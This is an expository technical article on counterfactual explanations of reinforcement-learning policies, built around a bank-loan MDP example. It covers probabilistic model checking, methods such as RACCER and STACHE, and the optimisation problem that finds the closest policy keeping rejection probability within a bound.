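# Counterfactual explanations of reinforcement-learning policies by strategy synthesis and formal verification

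## Policies, Markov decision processes and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of a policy describes how an agent would have had to behave differently to reach a goal it missed or to avoid a failure. For example, if a warehouse robot runs into a shelf, the explanation describes what it should have done instead. Such explanations are hard to find for agents trained by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. This rule is now usually a neural network, whose weights alone reveal little about what other actions would have achieved.

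*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, which explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions or one choice of action, and notes that counterfactual explanations are under-represented among them. One way to produce counterfactual explanations is to use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a stated requirement. These techniques need a mathematical model of the environment. An algorithm can use the model to search for a changed policy and prove that it meets the goal, but the proof holds only for that model.

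### A model with choices and chance

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, define it by four things:

- a finite set S of states;
- a finite set A of actions, at least one of them available in each state;
- an initial state s₀;
- a transition function δ, where δ(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.

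In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next states add up to 1 for any state and available action. They depend only on that state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent chooses the action, and the next state is then drawn at random according to these probabilities. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for each state and action, which drives the training. Verification does not need the reward, as Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*.

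Kobialka and colleagues use a bank loan application as their running example. A client can fill in the application alone or ask for a consultation first. A client who applies alone makes a mistake with probability 0.05 and then needs a consultation to fix it. If there is no mistake, the bank grants the loan straight away with probability 0.5 and otherwise sends the application back for rework. After a consultation (the state called Application+), the bank grants the loan with probability 0.9. A reworked application succeeds with probability 0.8. The client can also give up at several points, which counts as a rejection.

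| State | Action | Next state and its probability | Impatient client's probability of this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ (start) | Apply | Application 0.95, Error 0.05 | 1 |
| s₀ (start) | Consult | Consultation 1 | 0 |
| Error | Consult | Consultation 1 | 0.2 |
| Error | Quit | Rejected 1 | 0.8 |
| Consultation | Apply | Application+ 1 | 0 |
| Consultation | Quit | Rejected 1 | 1 |
| Application | (bank decides) | Granted 0.5, Rework 0.5 | no choice |
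| Application+ | (bank decides) | Granted 0.9, Rework 0.1 | no choice |
| Rework | Submit | Resubmit 1 | 0.3 |
| Rework | Quit | Rejected 1 | 0.7 |
| Resubmit | (bank decides) | Granted 0.8, Rejected 0.2 | no choice |

Granted and Rejected are end states: a run that enters one of them stays there.

In this example, the client is the agent and the bank is part of the environment. The explanation covers the client's behaviour rather than the bank's software because the client asks what to do differently, and a useful answer can only name actions that the client controls. In three of the states, only the bank makes a decision.

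The last column of the table is a policy. σ(s, a) is the probability that the policy σ picks action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in every state. The impatient client's policy does so only at the start and after a consultation, and mixes actions elsewhere. This policy is also memoryless, because its choice depends only on the current state. Formal-methods papers often call a policy a strategy or a scheduler, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) do in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial on the model checker Storm. The impatient client always applies without advice, quits four times in five after a mistake in the form, and quits after seven in ten requests for rework. In the rare case that the client goes to a consultation after a mistake, they quit straight afterwards.

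A neural network can fill the same column. Gross describes how COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to Storm, does this. It starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action in every state that the policy can reach, and adds only the states to which that action can lead. What follows therefore applies whether the choices come from a person's habits or from a trained network.

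### The probability of rejection

A policy σ turns a Markov decision process into a Markov chain, called the induced chain, in which the probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum, over all actions a, of σ(s, a) · δ(s, a, s′). In the impatient client's chain, for instance, Rework leads to Rejected with probability 0.7 and to Resubmit with probability 0.3. According to *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies the tool of that name to bridge maintenance, the induced chain captures everything observable about a policy: which states it visits, which transitions it takes, and how likely each outcome is. The chain contains no information about why a network prefers one action to another.

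The quantity of interest on the chain is a reachability probability, the probability that a run ever enters a given state or set of states. Let p(s) be the probability of ever reaching the target when the run starts from s. The target here is Rejected. Then p(target) = 1, and p(s) = 0 for every state from which no path leads to the target. For all other states,

p(s) = Σₐ σ(s, a) · Σₛ′ δ(s, a, s′) · p(s′).

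These are the Bellman equations. In each one, the chance of reaching the target from s is the average of the chances from the possible next states, weighted by how likely each of those states is. The calculation fails without the rule that sets some values to zero. The state Granted leads only to itself, so without the rule its equation would be p(Granted) = p(Granted), which any number satisfies.

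For the impatient client one can solve the equations by hand, working backwards from the end states:

- p(Resubmit) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- p(Rework) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76
- p(Application) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38
- p(Consultation) = 1, since the client always quits there
- p(Error) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1
- p(s₀) = 0.95 × 0.38 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.411

Under the impatient policy, the probability of rejection is 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) + 0.05 × 1 = 0.411. This is more than twice the maximum of 0.2 that Kobialka and colleagues set as the client's goal.

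Three routes contribute to this figure. Quitting at Rework contributes 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.3325. A mistake in the form, after which this client always eventually gives up, contributes 0.05. The bank's refusal of a reworked application contributes 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0285. About 93 per cent of the "rejections" are therefore clients who left, which fits the problem Kobialka and colleagues had in mind, where eligible people abandon the procedure after wasting their own time and the bank's.

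Working backwards suffices because the loan procedure never returns to an earlier state. If an agent can revisit states, the equations depend on one another and a program has to solve them together, which is routine because they are linear for a fixed policy. Storm computes the rejection probability on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, whereas simulation estimates it from a sample. In a simulation of a thousand impatient clients, the share rejected would typically be within about three percentage points of 0.411 and would vary from one sample to another.

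### Checking a policy and finding one

"At most a 20 per cent chance of rejection" is a requirement on behaviour over time, and a computer needs it in a formal language. Temporal logic is such a language. It adds operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, and its probabilistic versions attach a bound to the whole statement. Gross gives two formulas for a robot that has to cross a room:

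- P≤0.01 (eventually collision): the probability that the robot ever collides is at most 0.01.
- P≥0.99 (no collision until goal): with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches its goal and does not collide on the way.

A robot that never moves satisfies the collision formula but fails the "until" formula, so specifying only what must not happen may produce an agent that does nothing. A reward function is not a ready substitute for these formulas. As Gross observes, a penalty for collisions only trades them off against progress and cannot enforce a bound on their probability. The loan client's requirement, P≤0.2 (eventually Rejected), sets such a bound on the probability of rejection.

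Probabilistic model checking exhaustively analyses a model to compute whether such a formula holds or how probable the described behaviour is. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define verification of an MDP as a check that the formula holds under every possible policy. The loan procedure fails this check because a client who asks for a consultation and then quits is certain to be rejected. To check a single policy, the analyst builds the Markov chain it induces and checks the formula on that chain. For the impatient client, the computed probability is 0.411 and the bound is 0.2, so the requirement fails.

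Strategy synthesis is the task of finding a policy under which the formula holds. In the loan model, the best policy is for the client to consult first, then apply, then rework the application if the bank sends it back. The client is then rejected only if the bank returns the application (0.1) and refuses it after the rework (0.2), so the probability of rejection is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, the lowest any policy can achieve. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that for goals of this type, which only concern reaching a state, neither memory nor randomness can improve on the best deterministic choice. In a later review, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) describe a clear trend, strongest in robotics, from verifying a fixed system towards synthesising policies that are correct by construction.

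The 0.02 policy is sound advice for a new client but a poor explanation of what went wrong for the impatient one. It reverses the first decision as well as later ones, and it goes far below the limit of 0.2 that the client cared about. Someone who asks "what should I have done differently?" wants to know which changes to their own behaviour would have been enough.

### From one decision to a sequence

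The idea of a smallest sufficient change comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of several classes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, also use a loan as their example. A bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant learns what would have to change without learning how the program works.

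Let f be the classifier, x the actual input, c the class that the person wanted, and d a measure of distance between inputs. A counterfactual is usually defined as an input x′ that minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = c. The condition f(x′) = c, called validity, ensures that the proposed change brings about the desired outcome. Minimising the distance keeps the proposal near the person's actual circumstances. The result depends on the choice of d, which Wachter and colleagues leave to the case at hand.

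There may also be more than one closest input. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a toy classifier with three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 if the first two are both 1 or if the third is 1. The input (1, 0, 0) gets a 0, and changing either the second or the third feature alone flips the result. The usual definition accepts either change as the answer. The account of counterfactual statements that goes back to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis requires considering all the closest alternatives together, so reporting only one is correct but incomplete.

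The most direct way to apply this definition to an agent is to treat the policy as the classifier. The state is then the input x, the action is the class, and the explanation is a slightly different state in which the agent would have acted otherwise. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the existing methods did this, for example by generating altered screens of Atari games in which the agent would have chosen another move. Such an explanation can be valid, but it only describes how the surroundings would have had to differ for the agent to act differently. The person watching the robot hit the shelf wants to know whether different behaviour in the same surroundings would have helped.

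It is hard to judge whether changing a decision helps by looking at that decision alone. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) stress in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that the outcome of a sequence depends on all the actions together. In the loan model, completely reversing the impatient client's decision after a consultation, from quitting to always applying, lowers the probability of rejection only from 0.411 to about 0.402, because this client gets to a consultation in one run out of a hundred. For a client who begins with a consultation and is otherwise just as impatient, the same reversal cuts the probability of rejection from 1 to 0.076, so no score for the decision by itself could be right for both clients.

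Chance also complicates counterfactual explanations of policies. A classifier either returns the desired class or does not, but a client who follows the best possible policy is still rejected one time in fifty, so validity has to be defined as a bound on a probability. Even then, a probability over many runs does not determine what would have happened in a particular run. If a client quit at Rework, the MDP gives a 0.8 chance that a resubmitted application succeeds. But as Tsirtsis and colleagues explain, the MDP provides no way to take into account what the recorded run revealed about that client's luck. Answering a question about that run requires further assumptions about cause and effect.

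Another obstacle Gajcin and Dusparic list is that reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent of the training data that methods for classifiers often use to judge whether a proposed input x′ is realistic. This is less serious when a model is available, because an MDP specifies the available actions and their effects, so a changed policy can only use moves that the environment permits. The MDP does not, however, establish whether a real client would make those moves.

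Counterfactual explanations of policies keep the overall form used for classifiers, the smallest change that suffices. Kobialka and colleagues replace the input x with the whole policy, and the condition f(x′) = c with a bound on a reachability probability. Distance must then be measured between policies. They call the resulting policy a counterfactual strategy. For the loan client, it is the policy closest to the impatient one among all those that keep the probability of rejection at or below 0.2. COUNTERPOL, a 2023 method that *BXRL* (2026) describes, addresses a closely related problem, with a target level of performance instead of a bound on a probability.

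## Stating the question and building a model that can be checked

A counterfactual explanation can look for the closest policy that meets the goal, but there are other ways to ask what should have been different. Before computing anything, an analyst has to decide what the explanation may change. There are five options, illustrated here with the impatient loan client.

| What may vary | A question this can answer | A question it leaves open |
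|---|---|---|
| The state | In what similar situation would this client have submitted the rework instead of quitting? | Would submitting it have brought the loan? |
| The actions in one recorded run | Would the client who quit last Tuesday have got the loan by resubmitting? | What should such clients do in general? |
| The policy | What is the smallest change of habits that keeps the probability of rejection at or below 0.2? | Would that change have saved last Tuesday's application? |
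| The rule of behaviour | How would clients fare if they always took advice before applying? | Would a smaller change have been enough? |
| The task | How would the bank's procedure have to change to make a rejection probability of 0.01 possible? | What should the client have done under the present procedure? |

For a recorded run, Tsirtsis and colleagues look for the best alternative sequence that differs from the observed one in at most k actions. The record contains information about that client's luck, but this information no longer helps once the alternative has diverged far enough from the observed run. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem.

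A rule of behaviour prescribes how the client should act as well as where they should end up. "Take advice first, then apply" would lower the impatient client's probability of rejection to 0.076, but a less demanding rule might also have met the limit of 0.2.

Some goals cannot be achieved by any policy. No loan client can lower the probability of rejection below 0.02, so there is no counterfactual strategy for a target of 0.01. Only a change to the procedure can make that target achievable. If the bank accepted nine in ten reworked applications instead of eight, the best policy would lower the probability of rejection to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, study such changes for planning problems without chance. In their example, a driver has to deliver meat and coffee by truck, but the driver is at the coffee shop,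 the truck is at the depot, and nobody can walk between them. No valid plan exists, so a plan-based explanation has nothing to modify. One minimal change that makes the problem solvable is to start the driver at the depot.

The right choice depends mostly on what the person asking can change, which for a client is their habits and for a bank is its procedure. A developer debugging a network often wants to know what the network reacts to, which is a question about states.

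### A different state: RACCER

Most methods for finding a counterfactual state use a distance measure from work on classifiers and look for the smallest change in the features. In a sequential task, however, two states with similar features can be many steps apart. In the loan model, the bank has a form in both Application and Application+, and the two states differ only in whether the client had advice. Yet no sequence of actions leads from one to the other, because a client who has applied cannot go back for a consultation. Two states can also differ in many features and be one step apart, because chance can change much of the state without any action by the agent.

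Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, proposed an early method that measures distance in actions instead. It takes the state x, the action a′ that the user would have expected, the trained network M and a simulator of the environment. It then searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from x to a state x′ in which the network would choose a′. Three scores rate each sequence, and lower is better for all of them:

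- Reachability is the number of actions in A, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent would itself choose all the actions in A. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the single actions, which the method derives from the network's estimates of their value.
- Stochastic certainty is 1 − P(M(x′) = a′), where x′ is the state in which A ends. Despite its name, it measures uncertainty: the risk that the network will not choose a′ after all, because chance has changed the situation on the way.

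The fidelity score excludes counterfactuals that misrepresent the agent. Suppose an agent would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key, but it always prefers the blue one. The red-key explanation is valid but reveals little about how this agent behaves. The score penalises length a second time. Five actions that the agent would each choose with probability 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.33, which gives a fidelity score of 0.67.

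The search builds a tree with x at its root. In each round, the algorithm walks down the tree, preferring branches that have scored well but giving some weight to those it has rarely tried. At the end of the branch, it tries every available action, samples the resulting states, scores them by the weighted sum of the three measures and passes the scores back up the tree. After 300 rounds, it keeps only the states in which the network would choose a′ and returns the one with the best score.

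None of this is a proof. A limited search can miss the best sequence, and the method estimates certainty by replaying each sequence only ten times. If the true probability of success is 0.8, all ten replays succeed about one time in nine, and the method then estimates that the sequence always succeeds.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which trains a generative model to turn a state into a similar-looking one where the agent would act differently. They used two small grid worlds. In Stochastic GridWorld an agent has to shoot a dragon while trees regrow in its way, and in Frozen Lake it may fail to move on icy squares. The results for fully trained agents were:

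| | GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that got an answer | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Answers in which the agent does choose a′ | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Answers that obey the rules of the game | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reachability score | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Stochastic certainty score | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

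The last two rows exaggerate the difference. To score a state from GANterfactual-RL, Gajcin and Dusparic looked for it in a tree of the agent's possible runs and gave it the worst value, 1, if it was not there, so scores close to 1 mostly mean that the state was not found. RACCER's final filter also guarantees its 100 per cent validity. The share of all queries that received a valid answer is a fairer comparison. RACCER still does better on this measure, with about 75 per cent against 58 in GridWorld and 81 against 46 in Frozen Lake, but GANterfactual-RL was designed for images.

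RACCER found no counterfactual for 123 of 500 queries in GridWorld, but in 80 of these a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. That leaves 43 real misses, or 8.6 per cent of all the queries. In Frozen Lake there were 5 real misses in 400 queries. When the Frozen Lake agent had trained for only a tenth as long, RACCER answered 43.5 per cent of the queries. A user study of the explanations had mixed results.

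### After RACCER

RACCER only searches forward from the present state. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) adds two variants that replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm. RACCER-Advance also searches forward, for what could still change the decision. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and searches for what would have had to happen differently for the agent to decide otherwise now.

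*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) puts all three versions and GANterfactual-RL into a software library called EARL and tests them on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations and 38 state features. The original RACCER took 191 seconds per explanation, Rewind 71 and Advance 35. GANterfactual-RL took more than half a day to train and then less than a millisecond per explanation, but 18 per cent of the states it generated were impossible, for instance because a station held more bikes than it had room for. All four methods found an answer for 99 per cent of the states. But this task was easier than the one in the grid worlds, because any change of action counted as a success.

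*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) returns to distance between features but makes the search exact. Its algorithm starts from the state in question and changes one variable at a time by the smallest possible amount, working outwards until the action changes. It returns the smallest changes that alter the decision and the connected region of states in which the decision stays the same. In one state of a taxi game, the taxi was in the same cell as the passenger, and the trained agent chose to pick the passenger up. The region contained only three states, which differed in the destination. Moving the taxi by one cell, or moving the passenger, changed the action. The agent should behave this way, because the destination does not affect whether a pickup is possible.

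STACHE's result is exact for the network's decisions but does not cover their consequences. The algorithm never uses transition probabilities, and the states it returns may be unreachable from the original one. Proving that different behaviour would have led to a better outcome requires a model of what follows from each action.

### Where the probabilities come from

The analyst can write the model by hand, learn it from logs or derive it from a simulator.

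A written model lists the states, actions and probabilities in a modelling language. In PRISM, a language that Storm reads, each command gives an action, the condition under which it is available, and the possible results with their probabilities. The loan client's first choice takes two lines:

```
[apply]   s=start -> 0.95:(s'=application) + 0.05:(s'=error);
[consult] s=start -> 1.0:(s'=consultation);
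```

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, wrote such a model by hand for the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It has 717 states and 25 actions, which combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The model's numbers come from a benchmark that other researchers built from about 17,000 intensive-care records, and any error in these numbers carries over into every result. A written model has the advantage, which *COOL-MC* uses, that the same file can serve as the simulator for training the network and as the input for verification, so the network trains in exactly the environment that the model checker analyses.

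Where nobody knows the probabilities but a system has recorded many runs, automata learning can build the model. Kobialka and colleagues obtained their larger models this way, two of them from a bank's logs of loan applications. Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automata Learning versus Process Mining*, describe how a standard algorithm, Alergia, works:

1. It arranges the recorded runs in a tree, where runs share a path for as long as their events agree, and counts how many runs pass through each point.
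2. It merges points from which the runs continue in similar proportions.
3. It converts the counts into probabilities.

The result is a Markov chain. A variant that counts separately for each action produces an MDP.

Merging makes the model more general than the log, so it may allow runs that can never happen. The alternative is process mining, a family of techniques for reconstructing business processes from logs, which tends to leave out runs that could happen. Kobialka and colleagues compared the two and found that process mining gave more accurate models for sparse logs and automata learning for large, well-distributed ones, so they propose a hybrid that chooses between them automatically. Neither technique can supply probabilities for actions that nobody took. For example, if no client in the log asked for a consultation, the log contains no evidence of what a consultation achieves.

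A simulator returns one next state at a time but usually does not list all the possible next states or their probabilities. One can estimate these by running it repeatedly and counting, but the sample may miss rare events. If one client in twenty makes a certain mistake, the probability that none of twenty simulated clients makes it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The simulator must also be able to start from any state, so that one can try different actions from the same point. Many simulators only start from the beginning, and Gajcin and colleagues had to modify the bike-sharing environment so that it could start from any state.

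### Who controls which action

A counterfactual strategy can change any choice that the model assigns to the agent, so the model has to separate the agent's actions from everything that other people or chance decide. In the loan model by Kobialka and colleagues, each state where the bank makes a decision has only one action, called Provider. The client therefore has nothing to choose there, and the model represents the bank's decision only as probabilities.

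If a modeller made "grant" and "send back" two separate actions in the state Application, the synthesis algorithm would treat them as the client's options and recommend "grant", which only the bank can do. Such errors often produce results that are too good. Here, the lowest achievable probability of rejection would drop from 0.02 to 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, because only clients who make a mistake in the form could still be rejected. The surest check is to identify who performs each action whose probability the explanation changes.

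Models learned from logs are especially prone to this error, because a log mixes the events of all parties and someone has to assign each one to the client or the bank. Kobialka and colleagues print an explanation, for a model learned from a bank's log, in which the advice is to raise the probability of "Nabellen offer" and lower that of an action called "negative". The first label is Dutch for a follow-up phone call about an offer, and the bank normally makes such calls. The second is also the name of the bad outcome. Kobialka and colleagues interpret the advice as a request to the client not to cancel and to carry on with the process. Their interpretation is sensible, but a client could hardly work it out from the labels.

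### What counts as a state

Because the next state in an MDP depends only on the present state and action, the state variables must include everything from the past that still affects what happens next. The loan model has separate states Application and Application+ for this reason. If a log recorded both as "application received", the learning algorithm would have to infer the difference from the data.

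Whether it succeeds depends on how much data there is. Alergia treats two states s and s′ as different if, for some next event a,

|f(s, a)/n(s) − f(s′, a)/n(s′)| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n(s) + 1/√n(s′)).

Here n(s) is the number of recorded continuations from s, f(s, a) is the number that continue with a, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Lower values of α lead to more merging. For example, if the bank grants half of the applications made without advice and 90 per cent of those made with it, the difference is 0.4. With α = 0.05 and 100 applications of each type, the threshold is about 0.27, so the states stay separate. With 20 of each, the threshold is about 0.61, so the algorithm merges them.

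The merged state does not record whether the client had a consultation, so the bank seems to grant 70 per cent of all applications. A client who takes advice before applying, but is otherwise as impatient as before, would appear to face a rejection probability of 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.228 instead of the true 0.076. Good advice would then seem to exceed the limit of 0.2. One can detect the error by grouping the runs that pass through a state according to what happened before it. If the groups' later outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the state needs another variable.

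The same problem arises when the policy itself has memory. COOL-MC handles only memoryless policies, so it cannot directly handle a treatment plan that depends on a patient's history. Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state, which increases the number of states and transitions. The sepsis benchmark already includes one such variable, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours.

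Leaving out variables or grouping their values keeps the model small but loses detail. Each patient state in the sepsis model stands for a cluster of similar conditions, described by the average values of 47 clinical features. The model cannot distinguish between two patients in the same cluster, even if a doctor might treat them differently. The choice of variables also affects explanations that use counterfactual states because, as Elashkin and Grumberg point out, it affects which states are neighbours and therefore which change is the smallest.

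### From a neural network to a finite chain

Once there is a model, a program can combine it with the trained network. For a network that picks one action in each state, Gross gives this procedure:

1. Start at the initial state.
2. Add the state to the chain. Skip it if it is already there or has no bearing on the property to be checked.
3. Translate the state into the features that the network expects, and ask the network for its action.
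4. Look up in the model every state to which this action can lead, and copy the transitions with their probabilities.
5. Repeat from step 2 for each of these states.
6. When no new states appear, pass the chain and the formula to Storm.

The translation in step 3 is necessary because the model checker identifies each state by a number, while the sepsis network takes 47 clinical values as input. The translation must produce the same input format used in training, or the program will check the network on inputs it was never trained on.

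Suppose a network has learned the impatient client's most frequent choice in every state. At the start it chooses to apply, which adds Application and Error to the chain. From Application, the bank's decision leads to Granted or Rework. In both Error and Rework, the network chooses to quit, which leads to Rejected. This completes the chain with six of the model's nine states; the program never visits Consultation, Application+ or Resubmit. The probability of rejection is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.525.

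The figure for the actual impatient client is 0.411, because this client sometimes submits the rework. The same discrepancy can arise with any network that chooses randomly between actions if the program retrieves only the most probable one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) treats this shortcut as an estimate and compares it with a precise method. To get the exact value, step 3 has to retrieve the probability of every action, and step 4 has to follow each action with positive probability and weight its transitions by that probability. Checking the whole MDP gives only bounds on what any policy could achieve. For the loan, these bounds are 0.02 and 1, which are too wide to reveal much about one particular client.

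Building only the part of the model that the policy can reach may save a lot of memory, but the amount depends on the case. In the sepsis study, the chain still contained all 717 states, and only the number of transitions fell, from 112,821 to 35,045.

### Stating the goal precisely

Even with a correct model, the formula may not express what the user wants. In the sepsis model, the best possible policy gives a survival probability of 0.8751. Gross also computed the best probability of surviving without severe organ dysfunction, which was only 0.4667. Both calculations use the same patients and treatments, but the first formula counts every survivor as a success, including those who had severe organ dysfunction.

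A goal is too loose if it allows behaviour the user would not accept, as with the robot that avoids collisions by never moving. To see the error, one can use the model checker to generate a policy that meets the goal and follow a few of its runs from start to finish. It also helps to tighten the formula and see how far the best achievable probability falls, as it did for the sepsis patients.

A stricter formula requires further choices, because each word in it needs a definition that the computer can test. In the sepsis study, "severe" means a score in the top quarter on a standard scale of organ failure. A different cut-off would change the figure of 0.4667.

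## Computing the smallest change of strategy that reaches the goal

The definition of a counterfactual strategy by Kobialka and colleagues starts from an MDP, a policy σ, a target state t that the agent should avoid, a limit γ on the probability of reaching t, and a distance d between policies. The policy σ exceeds the limit. A policy σ* is a counterfactual strategy for σ if

- under σ*, the probability of reaching t from the initial state is at most γ, and
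- no other policy that keeps to the limit is closer to σ.

For the impatient loan client, t is Rejected and γ is 0.2. The definition covers all memoryless policies, including those that choose actions at random. A policy can minimize the probability of rejection without random choices, but the closest policy to σ usually needs them, because it differs from σ only enough to bring that probability down to γ.

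### Three distances between policies

Within a single state s, the change from σ to a new policy σ′ is the total variation distance between their action probabilities:

Δ(s) = ½ · Σₐ |σ(s, a) − σ′(s, a)|.

Δ(s) is the amount of probability that the new policy moves from some actions to others in state s. If the client quits at Rework with probability 0.2 instead of 0.7, and therefore submits with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3, then Δ(Rework) = ½ · (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The value is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the new policy uses only actions that the old one never took in that state.

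Kobialka and colleagues combine these values in three ways:

- d₀ is the number of states in which Δ(s) is greater than 0.
- d₁ is the average of Δ(s) over all states of the model.
- d∞ is the largest Δ(s) in any state.

The distance is a weighted sum, r₀·d₀ + r₁·d₁ + r∞·d∞, and all three weights are 1 in the experiments. If both policies are deterministic, every Δ(s) is 0 or 1. Then d₁ is d₀ divided by the number of states, and d∞ is 1 for any change, so the distance depends only on the number of states where the policies differ.

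For a change of 0.56 at Rework, Kobialka and colleagues give d₁ as 0.14, which is the average over the four states where the client has a choice. Their definition divides by the number of all states, which is nine in the loan model, so the value should be 0.06. The figures below follow the definition. The difference matters when the distances are added up, because counting states without a choice lowers d₁ and so reduces its influence on the result.

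### The same four properties as for classifiers

The definition carries over four properties that researchers commonly ask of counterfactual explanations for classifiers.

| Property | For a classifier | For a policy | What provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The changed input gets the desired class | The changed policy reaches t with probability at most γ | A constraint |
| Proximity | The input changes as little as possible | The action probabilities change as little as possible | d₁ and d∞ |
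| Sparsity | Few features change | Few decisions change | d₀ |
| Actionability | Only features that the person can influence change | Only actions that the agent controls change | The model |

Validity here depends on the outcome, whereas the survey by Gajcin and Dusparic defines it by whether the agent chooses the desired action, plan or policy.

Kobialka and colleagues describe sparsity as a minimal number of changed actions, but d₀ counts states, so a state in which the probabilities of three actions change counts once. d₀ also weights all states equally, although Gajcin and Dusparic point out that a measure of sparsity should reflect that some changes are harder to make than others. For example, a client may find it much easier to resubmit a form than to visit an adviser. An analyst who knows how difficult the changes are can weight each state accordingly in the sum without turning the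 problem into a harder class of problem.

### The optimisation problem

A solver has to find the new policy and its consequences together. Its unknowns are the new action probabilities σ′(s, a), the probability p(s) of reaching t from each state, the changes Δ(s), a variable z(s) for each state that can only be 0 or 1, and the three distances. It minimises r₀·d₀ + r₁·d₁ + r∞·d∞ under these constraints:

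1. **Action probabilities.** Every σ′(s, a) lies between 0 and 1, and in each state they add up to 1. Any numbers that satisfy this constraint form a policy.
2. **Consequences.** p(t) = 1, and p(s) = 0 in every state from which no policy can reach t. In all other states, the Bellman equation holds, with σ′ as the policy.
3. **Limit.** p(s₀) ≤ γ.
4. **Change in each state.** Δ(s) = ½ · Σₐ |σ(s, a) − σ′(s, a)|.
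5. **Number of changed states.** Δ(s) ≤ z(s) in every state, and d₀ = Σₛ z(s).
6. **Average and largest change.** d₁ is the sum of all Δ(s) divided by the number of states, and Δ(s) ≤ d∞ in every state.

Each 0/1 variable z(s) records whether the decision in state s changes. If the decision changes even slightly, Δ(s) is greater than 0 and the constraint forces z(s) to be 1. If it stays the same, the constraint allows both values, but a 1 would add r₀ to the total, so minimisation sets z(s) to 0. Similarly, the constraint on d∞ only requires it to be at least as large as every change, and minimisation lowers it to the largest one. Both encodings fail if a weight is negative, which the definition technically permits.

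The difficulty lies in the Bellman equations. For the start of the loan procedure, the equation is

p(s₀) = σ′(s₀, Apply) · (0.95 · p(Application) + 0.05 · p(Error)) + σ′(s₀, Consult) · p(Consultation).

This equation is linear when the policy is fixed. Here the action probabilities are unknown, and so are the values of p they multiply. An algorithm looking for the best possible policy can avoid these products by choosing the action with the lowest p in each state. That doesn't work for finding the closest policy, because how much the client has to change at one point depends on how much they change elsewhere. The products make the problem non-convex, which rules out the fastest standard methods.

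The problem also requires the original policy's action probabilities in every state, including those that the policy never reaches. When the policy is a neural network, COOL-MC queries the network only in states that the policy can reach, which is enough for verification. But a counterfactual strategy may reach other states, for example a consultation that the original policy never reaches, and the distance then depends on the network's action probabilities there.

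### Why a solution is a counterfactual strategy

Kobialka and colleagues prove that the optimisation problem has a solution exactly when a counterfactual strategy exists. The proof goes in both directions.

If the solver finds a solution, the first constraint ensures that its action probabilities form a policy. The Bellman equations and the limit ensure that this policy reaches t with probability at most γ. The minimised quantity equals the policy's distance to σ, so no policy within the limit is closer to σ.

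Conversely, suppose a counterfactual strategy exists. One can insert its action probabilities, compute the resulting reachability probabilities and distances, and set z(s) to 1 for each state s where the decision has changed. These values satisfy all the constraints, and they minimise the distance because the strategy is the closest one.

The second constraint sets p(s) to 0 only where no policy can reach t, but a new policy may make t unreachable from other states too. Suppose a client at Rework could also wait and stay there, and the new policy always waits. The client is then never rejected, so p(Rework) should be 0, but the equation becomes p(Rework) = p(Rework) and the solver can pick any value from 0 to 1. This does no harm, because the true reachability probabilities are the smallest values that satisfy the equations. A wrong value can only be too high, so if p(s₀) is within the limit,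 the true probability is too.

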